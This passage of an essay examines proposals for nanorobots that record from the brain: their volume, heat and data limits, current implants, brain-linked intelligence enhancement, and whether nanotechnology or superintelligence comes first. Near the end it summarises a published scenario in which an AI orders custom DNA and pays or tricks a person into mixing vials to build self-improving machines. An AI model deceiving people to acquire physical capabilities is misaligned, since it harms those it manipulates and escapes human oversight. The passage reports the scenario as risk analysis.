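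This estimate is probably much too high. Published figures for the share of bursting neurons range from 4% to 43%, and the calculation uses the highest. It also applies the cortical mixture to the cerebellum, which holds about 80% of the brain's neurons. The same paper cites measured rates for waking animals that would lower the cortical average to about 12 spikes per second. Peter Lennie's *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (2003) estimated the average from the cortex's energy use and got less than one spike per second.

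The data are also very repetitive, because when a neuron fires, nearly the same spike travels to all of its thousands of synapses, and this method counts it at every one. Martins and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their figure may therefore be an upper limit, but they argue that synapses process signals in ways the neuron's own spikes don't capture. Synapses differ, and each one changes with experience, but a robot could report such changes occasionally instead of recording every spike. Counting each spike once, at the neuron that fires it, gives about 1.6×10¹² spikes and 2×10¹³ bits per second even at the high firing rates they use, which is nearly 3,000 times less data than their figure.

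### Would they fit?

If every synapse had a device of one cubic micrometre, the devices would take up 242 cubic centimetres, or 18% of a 1,350-cubic-centimetre brain. The synaptobot is designed to be half that size, so the total would be 121 cubic centimetres, or 9%. Martins and colleagues describe this as just within the safe limit, which they take from Freitas's earlier work and put at somewhere between 1% and 10% of an organ's volume.

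Endoneurobots and gliabots would add 1.7 cubic centimetres to the synaptobots' volume, and the optical-fibre network that carries their data would add 30. The total would then be about 153 cubic centimetres, or 11%, which exceeds the top of the range. The trillion transporters have a combined volume of another 20 cubic centimetres, though they needn't all be in the brain at once. The skull can't expand to make room, and the fluid around the brain, which would be the easiest thing to displace, amounts to 150 cubic centimetres at most.

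The number of synapses matters a lot here, and nobody knows it precisely. *Nanotools for Neuroscience and Brain Activity Mapping* (Alivisatos 2013) used 100 trillion. With that count, the whole system would take up about 6%.

In another version of the design, each synaptobot monitors up to ten synapses, which shrinks the fleet to 12 cubic centimetres. The total falls to about 3%, most of it fibre. But synapses are on average almost 2 micrometres apart, and neighbouring synapses often belong to different cells. The reduction in volume therefore depends on whether a robot less than a micrometre wide, sitting inside one neuron, can extend its sensors on long stalks and sometimes push them through membranes.

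### Would they overheat the brain?

The brain gives off 15 to 25 watts. If the robots may add 2 watts, or about a tenth, they can use up to 4.6×10⁻¹⁶ joules to record each of the 4.31×10¹⁵ spikes per second.

This is about 150,000 times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit at body temperature, so physics does not rule it out, but it is very little for engineers to work with. At the efficiency Drexler calculated for his nanocomputer, 10¹⁶ instructions per joule, it is enough for fewer than five instructions per spike. The proposed synaptobot's processor can perform 100 million operations per second. At Drexler's efficiency, 242 trillion of these running at full speed would use 2.4 megawatts, so they would have to be idle almost all the time. The hundredfold reduction in energy use that Merkle hopes for from reversible computing would allow several hundred instructions per spike, which starts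 to look usable.

The sensors would be short of power too. Dividing 2 watts equally among the synapses would provide about 8 femtowatts (millionths of a billionth of a watt) for each. At a tenth of a volt, this would push only about 50 electrons through a transistor in each 0.1-millisecond reading. That number would vary randomly by about seven electrons, enough to blur the shape of the spike.

The 2-watt allowance is stricter than it needs to be, though. Blood flows through the brain at roughly three-quarters of a litre per minute and carries away about 50 watts for every degree it warms. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Freitas expects a typical medical nanodevice to use between 1 and 1,000 picowatts (trillionths of a watt). Even at 1 picowatt each, one robot per synapse would give off 242 watts and warm the blood by nearly 5 degrees, which could well be fatal. The robots at each neuron would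 give off about 2,800 picowatts, while Freitas puts the output of a typical human cell at 30 to 480.

With ten synapses per robot, the robots would give off 24 watts and warm the blood by half a degree. A patient could probably tolerate that average rise if no spot got much hotter. But Freitas's nanorobots usually burn glucose with oxygen from their surroundings, and these would use about as much fuel as the brain does. Assigning ten synapses to each robot therefore seems necessary to limit heat as well as volume, and even then the robots must run on the least power Freitas considers typical.

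### Getting the data out

The fibre network also comes from *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, where Freitas designed it for a whole human body. It consists of four nested grids, with fibres 100 micrometres, 1 millimetre, 1 centimetre and 10 centimetres apart. Their combined volume is 30 cubic centimetres. The thickest cables can carry 10¹⁸ bits per second. The network alone uses about 6 watts, which exceeds the 2-watt allowance.

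Whether the network's capacity is enough depends on what the robots send. If every synapse sends a reading every 0.1 milliseconds, the total is 2.4×10¹⁸ readings per second. That is more than twice the capacity at one bit per reading, and about nineteen times the capacity at a more realistic eight bits. The compressed rate of 5.52×10¹⁶ bits per second would use less than 6% of the capacity, but each robot would have to search about 560 readings for every spike, find the spike and summarise its shape. An ordinary processor couldn't do that in those few instructions per spike, so the designers would need a special circuit that responds only when the voltage jumps.

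Robots would need to store data on several spikes and send it in one message. Freitas puts a simple message at 200 bits, 88 of them for the addresses of the sender and receiver. Sending a separate message for each spike would use 86% of the network's capacity.

Getting data from the robots to the fibre is a harder problem. In the original design, the robots send it by sound, and Freitas calls these links the system's "principal bottleneck". Each crossing point in the finest grid can receive about a million bits per second this way. In a brain, the cube of tissue around each point contains roughly 64 neurons and 180,000 synapses, which would produce 41 million bits per second at the compressed rate. Raising the sound links to that speed across the brain would generate about 30 watts of heat, again more than the brain itself produces.

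Robots that dock directly with the fibre could avoid this. The brain has little more than 1% of the body's volume, so if all the fine fibre meant for a body went into the brain, the threads would be only about 12 micrometres apart and every robot would be close to one. However, the fibre's 30 cubic centimetres push the full design over its volume limit. This arrangement also doesn't address the first step, in which a synaptobot passes its data to an endoneurobot that may be centimetres away along the axon.

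The data then has to leave the head. Martins and colleagues propose wireless transmitters in or near the skull, and expect the connection to outside computers to be the ultimate bottleneck. They mention a transatlantic cable that carries 160 trillion bits per second. The data from one person's brain would fill 345 such cables, or about an eighth of one if each spike were counted only once.

Most of these difficulties come from trying to monitor every synapse. *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (Marblestone and colleagues, 2013) set a more modest target of recording the activity of every neuron in a mouse brain at a resolution of one millisecond. With 75 million neurons and one bit per neuron per millisecond, that is 75 billion bits per second. The equivalent for a human brain is about 86 trillion. Marblestone and colleagues allowed a recording method to displace at most 1%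 of the brain's volume, a much stricter limit than Martins's. In a human, that is 13.5 cubic centimetres, less than half the volume of the fibre network.

"Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording" concluded that every existing method of recording activity across a whole brain needed to improve by orders of magnitude. Brain tissue scatters visible light, so a camera can't image deep neurons clearly. An electrode picks up only nearby cells, so covering a whole brain takes a huge number of them. For tiny devices embedded in tissue, radio would need too much power to carry much data, while infrared light and ultrasound looked more promising. Even those would work only if microelectronics became far more energy-efficient, which is one improvement that atomically precise construction is supposed to provide.

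### What researchers have put into animals

The ultrasound approach led to neural dust. Physics Today's *Neural dust particles could one day be used to monitor brain activity* (2013) described a proposal by Dongjin Seo and colleagues at Berkeley to scatter tiny sensors through the cortex and power them from a transceiver under the skull. According to Martins and colleagues, the sensors would be 10 to 100 micrometres across, and ultrasound could deliver more than ten million times as much power to them as radio waves could. In 2016, the Berkeley group demonstrated the idea in living animals with a device about 3 millimetres long. Surgeons placed it on a nerve in a rat's leg, and it recorded signals from the nerve and from a muscle. The method worked, but the device was nearly five billion times the volume of a synaptobot.

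In 2025 a group led from Cornell described a much smaller implant, about 300 micrometres long and 70 wide, that draws power from a light beam and sends data back as infrared pulses. It recorded brain activity in mice for more than a year.

Particles can be far smaller than devices with circuits because they contain none. Magnetoelectric particles turn a magnetic field into an electric one. In *Magnetoelectric 'spin' on stimulating the brain* (2015), Guduru and colleagues injected about 10 micrograms of them, on the order of 100 billion particles each 30 nanometres wide, into the tail veins of mice. A magnet pulled some into the brain, and a second, changing magnetic field altered the animals' brain waves. Kozielski and colleagues (2021) injected similar particles directly into a deep region of the mouse brain and used a magnetic field to change how the animals moved.

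Light-converting particles absorb infrared light, which passes through tissue fairly well, and emit blue light. Chen and colleagues (2018) injected them into mice with neurons genetically altered to respond to blue light. Infrared light from outside the skull then made neurons deep in the brain release dopamine. Neither kind of particle can target a specific cell, and neither transmitted any recordings. Such particles also raise safety questions. Martins and colleagues note that at least 90% of nanoparticles injected into a vein end up in other tissues, and that some kinds may damage the brain's dopamine and serotonin systems.

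Flexible electrodes have a better safety record. Charles Lieber's group at Harvard made a mesh less than a micrometre thick and centimetres long that rolls up inside a syringe and unfolds in the brain. In mice it tracked individual neurons for eight months or more, and after a year the researchers saw no sign of the scarring that stiff implants cause. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues described a version that reaches the brain through blood vessels less than 100 micrometres wide. It recorded single neurons in rats without open-skull surgery.

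The closest thing to Martins's route into the brain is Circulatronics, from Deblina Sarkar's group at MIT. In *A nonsurgical brain implant enabled through a cell–electronics hybrid for focal neuromodulation*, Yadav and colleagues (2025) attached electronic devices smaller than a cell to monocytes, a type of white blood cell, and injected them into the veins of mice. Monocytes move towards inflammation, so they crossed the blood-brain barrier and carried the devices to a part of the brain that the researchers had deliberately inflamed. Each device is essentially a tiny solar cell. When the researchers shone near-infrared light on the head, the devices stimulated neurons with a precision of about 30 micrometres. They reported no harm to the animals' movement or cognition.

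*Merging Brain and AI at the Nanoscale*, MIT Media Lab's notice for a talk by Sarkar scheduled for autumn 2026, presents this as a step towards "synthetic electronic neurons" that could expand human thinking. So far, however, the devices only stimulate and don't record. They reach inflamed tissue, so a healthy brain would need some other signal to guide them. Their precision of thirty micrometres is excellent for brain stimulation, but a region that size can include several neurons and thousands of synapses.

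None of these devices is a nanorobot in Freitas's sense. In Circulatronics the monocyte steers the device, a magnet or syringe directs the particles, and all of the devices depend on external power. None can find a particular neuron, move to a particular synapse, process what it measures, pass data to a neighbouring device or leave on command. Nobody has built any of them with atomic precision.

Engineers have combined some of these abilities in larger machines. *Microscopic robots that sense, think, act, and compute* (Lassiter et al., 2025) describes programmable robots that swim, measure temperature and run on light. Each robot is roughly 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres, about six million times the volume of a synaptobot, and swam in a laboratory dish.

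### Conventional implants

The brain-computer interfaces people have today use ordinary electrodes, usually implanted by a surgeon. These are the leading devices with public results in humans.

| Implant | Electrodes | Position | Results in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink N1 | 1,024 | Flexible threads in the cortex | Cursor control; 21 people in trials by January 2026 |
| Utah arrays in the BrainGate2 trial | 256 | Stiff needles in the cortex | Attempted speech turned into text with up to 97.5% of words correct |
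| Precision Layer 7 | 1,024 | Thin film on the surface | Temporary recordings; US clearance in 2025 for up to 30 days |
| Paradromics Connexus | 421 | Fine wires in the cortex | Brief first recording during surgery in 2025 |
| Synchron Stentrode | 16 | Vein beside the motor cortex | Basic control of a computer, without open brain surgery |

The speech result, which Card and colleagues published in 2024, came from a man with motor neurone disease who could no longer speak intelligibly. The system handled a vocabulary of 125,000 words with 256 electrodes, so a useful link evidently doesn't require a near-complete recording, at least when the task is to work out which muscles someone is trying to move.

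The safety record is fairly good but based on few people. A review of the BrainGate trials covered 14 participants and more than 12,000 days of implantation, with six serious device-related adverse events and no infections inside the skull. Synchron reported no serious device-related events causing death or permanent disability in its first four patients over a year. Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, said only about 15% of his implant's threads stayed in place, though he later set a record for controlling a cursor with a brain implant, at about 8 bits per second.

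Electrode counts are rising quickly. In 2025 a team led from Columbia University described a chip with 65,536 electrodes on a film 50 micrometres thick, which it had tested in pigs and monkeys. The chip rests on the surface of the brain and can record from 1,024 electrodes at a time. If each electrode followed one neuron, covering every neuron in a human brain would take about 1.3 million such chips, and most of those neurons are far below the surface.

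## Whether a connected or altered brain would be much more intelligent

Suppose engineers solve every problem of size, heat and data, and nanorobots can safely record from and stimulate any neuron in a healthy person. That person could presumably operate a computer without moving. Whether they would also get better at mathematics, or at anything else that takes intelligence, depends on what limits human thinking.

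### Kurzweil's artificial neocortex

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicted that around 2030 nanobots would add fast wireless connections to the brain's hundred trillion slow ones and let brains communicate directly with each other. He expected that by the end of the 2030s they would also suppress existing connections and add wholly artificial networks.

In Engadget's *Hitting the books* (2019), an interview by the writer Martin Ford, Kurzweil argues that our ancestors gained more neocortex about two million years ago and used it for more abstract thinking, which led to language, music and technology. He says the growth had to stop because babies' heads would no longer have fitted through the birth canal. He wants to connect the top layers of the neocortex to an artificial one in the cloud, which could keep growing.

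| Statement | When the link arrives | Gain by 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| *The Singularity Is Near*, 2005 | About 2030 | Machine intelligence a billion times all human intelligence of 2005 |
| Interview with Ford, 2019 | 2030s | A billionfold |
| *The Singularity Is Nearer*, 2024 | 2030s | Thousands of times at first, then "many millions-fold" |

His usual figure is now a millionfold increase in intelligence. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* quotes him using it in an interview about nanobots that would enter the brain through its capillaries. KRWG's *It's only a matter of time before your mind merges with AI* (2025), a page for a radio interview, has the prediction of a merger with AI in its title.

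Kurzweil told Ford that the billion came from thirty annual doublings of the cloud's power. But a link that arrived in 2032 would leave time for only thirteen doublings before 2045, a factor of about 8,000, so most of the billion would come from growth in computers before anyone connects to them. The later figures fit together better, because in *The Singularity is Nearer* computing per dollar doubles every sixteen months, which would turn a few thousand in 2032 into a few million by 2045.

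The bigger problem is that Kurzweil treats a multiple of computing power as a multiple of intelligence. He puts one brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which four or five of Nvidia's B200 chips would match at their rated speed. By that estimate, anyone who rents 4,500 of them can already use a thousand brains' worth of computing through a keyboard. Kurzweil told Ford that whether a brain extender sits inside the body is "an arbitrary distinction". If so, the only advantage of nanorobots over the rented chips is that they replace the keyboard with a direct connection to the brain.

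Ray Kurzweil evidently thinks a brain connected to AI would be much more intelligent. In September 2026, as a new adviser to the company Subsense, he described smartphones as a barrier that slows people's access to the power of AI (Oreskovic 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). Subsense hopes to send nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and control them with magnetic coils in a cap. It has raised $27 million and is still experimenting on mice.

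His argument from evolution is more interesting, because extra cortex plausibly did make our ancestors more intelligent. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, more than twice the usual estimate for a chimpanzee. But the long-finned pilot whale has around 37 billion in its neocortex. In humans, Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) pooled studies of brain volume and intelligence and found a correlation of 0.24, so volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in test scores. More cortex probably helps, but a lot depends on how it is organised.

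### Ten bits per second

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that healthy people can already get most of the benefits of an implant through their eyes and hands, without the risks of surgery. The retina sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the cortex specialises in interpreting them. A device that delivered more data would not make its owner think or learn much faster unless the tissue that interprets the data improved too. That tissue includes almost the whole brain, and an artificial replacement for it would be a general artificial intelligence, which people could use without implanting it.

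Zheng and Meister (2025), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated how much information people express in their actions. A very good typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces 10 bits per second. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first studies it for about five and a half seconds. The cube has 4.3×10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so specifying one takes 65 bits, and the champion absorbs roughly 12 bits per second. Memory contests and fast computer games give similar figures. The senses, by contrast, collect around a billion bits per second.

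Zheng and Meister reached the same conclusion as Bostrom. Elon Musk founded Neuralink partly to speed up communication with computers, but they predicted that he would communicate through its implant at about 10 bits per second and might as well use a telephone. Neuralink's first patient has reached about 8 bits per second, which is an enormous gain for a man who can't move his hands but would be no improvement for a fast typist.

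Sauerbrei and Pruszynski replied in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025) that the estimate of 10 bits per second leaves out the continuous, mostly unconscious control of the body, such as the adjustments that keep a person upright. The estimate also measures how much information thought produces, which is a poor guide to its quality. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so choosing one conveys only about 5 bits, even if a grandmaster spends twenty minutes on it. The estimate is therefore better evidence of how fast people can exchange ideas with a machine than of how much they could gain from each exchange.

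### What a direct link might add

Supporters of brain links can reply that the bottleneck lies in the senses, the muscles and the narrow stream of conscious attention, and that a direct link could go around all three. The simplest gain would be time. If typing, clicking and reading take up a fraction f of a task, removing them completely makes the task faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f).

Removing 40% of the time a task takes makes the work about 1.7 times as fast, and removing 90% makes it ten times as fast. A millionfold gain would be possible only if the person's own thinking already took up just a millionth of the time. The machine would then be doing nearly all the work, and disconnecting the person would make little difference.

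A link might instead enlarge working memory, the small store of things a person can keep in mind at once. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), Nelson Cowan put its capacity at about four items. Someone who could hold eight might follow an argument that now requires pencil and paper. People with better working memory also tend to score higher on intelligence tests. However, Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) pooled the studies of working-memory training and found that it improved performance on similar memory tasks without raising intelligence. A device that added real capacity might do more than practice, but it would have to hold the extra items in a form the cortex could use, and nobody knows what that form is.

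Joining several brains is a more radical proposal. In 2019, Martins and colleagues expected nanorobots to make such links possible within 20 to 30 years, along with instant access to almost any human knowledge and "transparent shadowing", in which one person experiences episodes from another's life. The demonstrations so far are very simple. In *BrainNet* (2019), Jiang and colleagues connected three people at a time to play a game like Tetris. Two of them could see the whole screen, and electrodes on their scalps detected whether they wanted to rotate the falling block. Magnetic pulses then conveyed each answer to the third person, who either saw a flash or didn't. The five groups made the right choice 81% of the time. Each message carried one bit, which the senders could have communicated faster by speaking.

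The bundle that joins the two halves of the brain has about 200 million fibres, and a link between two people might need a similar number before their thinking merged. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born joined at the head in 2006, have a natural bridge of tissue between their brains. Their family and doctors report that each can sense some of what the other sees and feels. They still have separate personalities, and nobody has reported that the connection makes them unusually intelligent. But one pair of twins isn't enough evidence to show what an engineered link would do.

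Distance would limit what a neocortex in the cloud could do. Martins and colleagues put the round trip for data between New York and London at 90 milliseconds, several times longer than a signal takes to cross from one half of the brain to the other. An artificial region that had to work in step with neighbouring brain regions would therefore need to run on a computer nearby. A distant computer could still answer occasional questions, but it would be much more like a search engine than a piece of cortex.

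### What the brain would have to learn

Bostrom also doubted that people could download knowledge from one another. *SRG 4*, another part of the online reading guide to his book, summarises his argument that each brain represents concepts in its own way rather than in a standard format. Copying the activity of a chemist's neurons into a lawyer's brain would therefore not teach the lawyer chemistry. A system would have to translate between the two brains, and building it would require knowing what the patterns of activity meant in each.

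He considered a more hopeful possibility, that a brain with a permanent connection might learn to use it, as an infant's brain learns to use signals from its eyes and ears. Cochlear implants show that adults can do this to some extent. About 22 electrodes stand in for roughly 30,000 nerve fibres, and people who lost their hearing after learning to talk often understand speech well within a year. Adults who have been deaf since birth usually gain much less. This suggests that the implants succeed partly because the recipient's cortex has already learned to recognise speech, and no one's cortex would have learned to recognise a wholly new kind of signal.

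Experiments with monkeys show a similar limit. Sadtler and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, let monkeys move a cursor with the activity of neurons in their motor cortex, then changed the rule that turned activity into movement. The monkeys adapted within hours if the new rule used combinations of activity that their neurons already tended to produce, but did much worse if it required unfamiliar combinations. Oby and colleagues (2019) found that monkeys could learn to produce some unfamiliar combinations over several days of gradual training. Learning to use an artificial neocortex would presumably be far harder than learning a new way to move a cursor.

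The artificial neocortex would need training too. If engineers trained it in advance, it would already be an AI system that people could use through a screen. If it started out blank, like a child's cortex, it would have to learn from its owner's experience, and children take most of two decades to become capable adults. A faster computer wouldn't help much, because the owner would still gain experience at the usual speed.

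### Altering the brain itself

Neurohacking avoids the problem of translation by improving the brain's own tissue. One proposed change is to make its signals faster. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres per second, but many in the cortex carry them at only a few. Replacing a 10-centimetre fibre that carries signals at 5 metres per second with an electrical conductor would save 20 milliseconds. But a neuron typically also takes 10 to 20 milliseconds to add up its inputs, and a thought passes through many neurons. Faster fibres might also make the brain learn the wrong things, because it strengthens or weakens synapses according to which signals arrive first, often by only a few milliseconds.

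Speeding up the cells themselves would take more energy. If energy use rose in proportion to speed, a brain running ten times as fast would give off about 180 more watts of heat and warm the blood passing through it by more than 3 degrees. Large increases in speed would probably require replacing the cells with something more efficient, which amounts to Moravec's gradual form of uploading.

The philosopher David Pearce would rather add neurons. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, he imagines people using stem cells to grow more brain tissue and reshaping their skulls to make room for it. Every neuron would have its own team of nanobots to maintain it. People would also edit their own genes, and each improvement would help them design the next. The "synthetic electronic neurons" that MIT Media Lab described would be an artificial version of Pearce's extra neurons.

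Experiments in mice provide some evidence that extra cells can help. Han and colleagues (2013) gave newborn mice human cells that develop into glia. As adults, these mice learned several tasks faster than ordinary mice. But human glia are larger and more complex than mouse glia, and the experiment doesn't show what a human would gain from more human cells. New neurons would also have to form useful connections, and the developmental processes that guide young neurons into place have largely finished in an adult.

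Plasticity, the brain's ability to change its connections, is another target. In 1999 Joe Tsien's group gave mice extra copies of a gene for NR2B, part of a receptor that helps synapses strengthen during learning. The mice learned and remembered better but were also more sensitive to pain. Pearce suggests that a person with the same alteration might add a variant of the gene SCN9A that reduces pain. He admits that complications would multiply with each further change and that proper human trials would take decades.

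Repair looks more promising than any of these, because it needs no new design. Scores on tests of reasoning and mental speed typically fall by at least one standard deviation, or 15 IQ points, between people's twenties and their seventies. Nanorobots that could restore an old brain to its earlier condition would give many people a larger gain than any current drug does. They would have to repair the tissue without erasing fifty years of memories, which are stored in the same synapses. Repair would not make people more intelligent than they were at 25, though they would know much more.

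### Why evolution hasn't done it already

Algernon's Law is Yudkowsky's rule that simple improvements to the mind have drawbacks. It is named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically increased intelligence doesn't last. The NR2B mice fit the rule well. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2009) turned the idea into a question for anyone who proposes an enhancement: if it is an improvement, why haven't we already evolved that way? They described several kinds of good answer.

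Some trade-offs that may have limited the size of our ancestors' brains have changed. An adult brain uses about 20 watts, or roughly 400 kilocalories a day. A 10% increase would take another 40 kilocalories a day, less than half a banana provides. That might have mattered to most of our ancestors in a bad year, but few people in rich countries would notice it. Caesarean sections have also reduced the danger of a large head at birth.

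Evolution favours traits that leave more surviving descendants, but people can have other goals. Someone who wants to prove theorems might accept a change that made them less alert to threats or less interested in social rank, even if it would have left their ancestors with fewer children.

**Limits on what evolution can build or reach.** No animal has metal wiring, because cells can't make it. Evolution also works by small steps, each of which must survive, so it can't easily reach a better design if all the intermediate versions are worse. Pearce relies heavily on this answer, arguing that intelligent designers could build what natural selection could never reach. Designers could also act quickly, whereas evolution may not have had time to adjust to recent conditions.

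The third answer is the most relevant to nanotechnology, which could in principle supply new materials and rebuild many parts at once. Nanotechnology could also take advantage of abundant food by bringing more fuel and oxygen to the brain. For different goals, drugs or altered genes might work just as well. But making many changes at once only helps if the designer knows which design will work. Evolution tests each change in living animals, and a designer who skips the intermediate steps loses the information those tests provide.

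Any strong version of the law is hard to reconcile with the fact that some people are far more intelligent than average without obvious drawbacks. Calvin and colleagues (2011) pooled studies of more than a million people and found that each additional 15 points of IQ in youth was associated with a 24% lower risk of death during the follow-up period. One likely explanation is that everybody carries many slightly harmful mutations that selection hasn't yet removed. *SRG 4* mentions a proposal to remove them from embryos, which it calls "spell-checking". That would raise intelligence without any new design, but it relies on genetics.

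### What trials in people have found

The nearest thing to a memory implant is a prosthesis for the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps form memories. Hampson and colleagues (2018) tested one in eight people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients saw a picture and had to pick it out from several others after a short delay. The researchers recorded neurons in two connected areas of the hippocampus and fitted a model that predicted the second area's activity from the first's when the patient remembered correctly. On later trials, they stimulated the second area with the predicted pattern. Performance improved by 37%, and by 35% on a test with a longer delay.

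A follow-up by Roeder and colleagues (2024) tried a simpler method in 14 patients, using fixed patterns of stimulation for categories of picture, such as animals or tools. Memory changed significantly in about 22% of the combinations of patient and category, a much less impressive result because a change can be for the worse.

In a study by Ezzyat and colleagues (2018), a program monitored brain activity in 25 people with epilepsy as they studied lists of words. It stimulated the side of the brain only when it predicted that they were about to forget a word, and didn't try to write a particular memory. The participants recalled about 15% more words. The same group later reported a 19% gain in eight people with brain injuries. Timing and location seem to matter a great deal, because when Jacobs and colleagues (2016) stimulated the hippocampus and a neighbouring region in 49 patients without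 this kind of guidance, memory got worse.

All these percentages are relative to the patients' own performance without stimulation, and many of the patients had poor memories. Someone who normally gets 90% of the answers right can't improve by 37% on the same test. The best methods are also limited, because Hampson's model imitates the activity that accompanies a patient's own successes, and Ezzyat's program prevents lapses. Either might let a person always remember as well as they do at their best, which would be valuable, but neither contains a pattern for remembering better than that.

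Studies of brain stimulation from outside the skull have had mixed results. Horvath and colleagues (2015) pooled studies of single sessions of weak direct current, passed through the scalps of healthy people, and found no reliable effect on cognition. Grover and colleagues (2022) studied 150 people aged 65 to 88, using alternating current tuned to particular brain rhythms for 20 minutes a day over four days, and reported memory improvements that lasted a month. That is encouraging, but people in this age group have decline to reverse.

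Cognitive-enhancing drugs help healthy adults very little. Roberts and colleagues (2020) pooled the trials and found average improvements of 0.21 standard deviations from methylphenidate (Ritalin) and 0.12 from modafinil, equivalent to about 3 and 2 IQ points if the effects carried over to an intelligence test. In a trial with 40 volunteers, Bowman and colleagues (2023) found that such drugs made people work harder on a difficult packing puzzle but choose their moves less well. Giving people creatine, which helps cells store energy, directly tests the argument that scarce energy limited the evolution of intelligence. Sandkühler and colleagues (2023) gave it to 123 people for six weeks and estimated a gain of 1 to 2.5 IQ points, though the true effect could be zero.

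No brain implant has yet made a healthy person more intelligent, and researchers have hardly tried, since surgery is hard to justify in people who aren't ill. C5N's *Aseguran que la fusión entre el cerebro humano y la inteligencia artificial* notes that current interfaces only assist patients. Its example from 2026 is a system that lets people with paralysis control the speech and gestures of a digital avatar. Engineers know what such a system should do because healthy people already speak and gesture.

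### Methods that don't need nanotechnology

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, the LessWrong writer TsviBT (2024) compared ways to produce many people who are very good at solving hard problems, including links between brains, prosthetic connections within one brain, transplanted neurons and gene editing in adults. He was most confident in germline engineering (choosing or changing the genes of embryos). He warned that the numbers in his comparison were made up, so they can't serve as estimates. But his ranking makes sense given the evolutionary objection, because embryo selection only combines gene variants that already exist in healthy people.

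Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, calculated how much intelligence might be gained by choosing the most promising of several embryos, if geneticists could predict intelligence well. They also considered iterated selection, in which laboratories would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, make new embryos and choose again. Karavani and colleagues (2019) estimated the gain with the much weaker predictors available then. In 2024 the *Guardian* reported that the company Heliospect was offering prospective parents a gain that it claimed was more than 6 IQ points. For comparison, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) pooled studies of education's effect on intelligence, covering 600,000 people.

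| Method | Estimated gain in IQ points | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One more year of school | 1 to 5 | Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, measured |
| Methylphenidate | about 3, while it lasts | Converted from Roberts and colleagues |
| Best of about ten embryos, 2019 predictors | about 2.5 | Karavani and colleagues, simulated |
| Best of ten embryos, much better predictors | about 11.5 | Shulman and Bostrom, calculated |
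| Best of ten, repeated for ten rounds | up to 130 | Shulman and Bostrom, calculated |

The last row should carry much less weight than the others. It extends a formula far beyond the range of any human who has ever lived, and nobody can yet make human eggs and sperm from embryonic cells reliably enough to try the method. Harmful interactions between genes could also appear long before the tenth round. Even so, it is the only large gain in the table, and clinics already perform the method's basic step, choosing among embryos.

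The main disadvantage of genetic enhancement is that the children need at least twenty years to grow up. Devices that improved adult brains could work much sooner and help people who are already alive. No comparable calculation of the gain in intelligence exists for these devices, because there is no population with artificial neocortices to study, whereas geneticists can at least correlate variants with test scores in a million people.

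## Which would come first, nanotechnology or superintelligence

Nanotechnology can lead to superintelligence only if it arrives first, or if machine intelligence can't advance past some point without atomically precise hardware. If superintelligence comes first, people may still want nanocomputers and nanorobots, but a superintelligence will probably design them.

### The two orders

In the 2005 postscript to his paper on brain-scale computing, Bostrom described how nanotechnology might come before superintelligence. Mature nanotechnology could make uploading possible. An upload would start with the original brain's abilities, but on a fast computer it would think much faster. Bostrom called this weak superintelligence. People might then improve the upload's architecture until it was better than a human mind as well as faster.

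Bostrom's 2009 essay supports the opposite order. He suggested that human brain power is arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation. If so, a large increase in intelligence should speed up nanotechnology along with everything else. He also expected a superintelligence to be "much better at inventing than we are".

In a series on the singularity for the magazine *GOOD*, Anissimov and Mijic wrote that relying on human factories and human helpers would slow a superintelligence down, and that machines that copy themselves would be a way around both. They considered nanoscale machines the ultimate version, and thought it possible that "the most direct route to nanofactories is through smarter-than-human intelligence".

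*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky 2008) gave a worked example in which an AI learns to design proteins that do particular jobs, then emails the DNA sequences to laboratories that make molecules to order. It pays somebody to mix the vials, or tricks them into it. The proteins form a crude machine that takes instructions, perhaps from sound waves in the beaker, and builds a better machine, which builds a better one still. Yudkowsky imagined this might take about a week once the AI could solve protein folding.

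The order also affects how dangerous the two technologies would be. Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), argued that a superintelligence could help protect people against the misuse of nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive its dangers without that help and then face those of superintelligence.

### Where the two technologies stood in 2026

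By 2026 the best mechanosynthesis had produced short carbon chains on a very cold surface. AI had advanced much further using only conventional chips.

The research organisation METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, based on how long those tasks take skilled humans. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR's table from January put GPT-4, released in 2023, at three and a half minutes. The tasks are mostly in software, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

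FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch corrected the set between those dates, reducing it from 50 problems to 43, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. The problems also have answers that a computer can check, unlike most scientific questions.

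AI agents did less well at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The study covered only two cases, and developers have since released stronger models.

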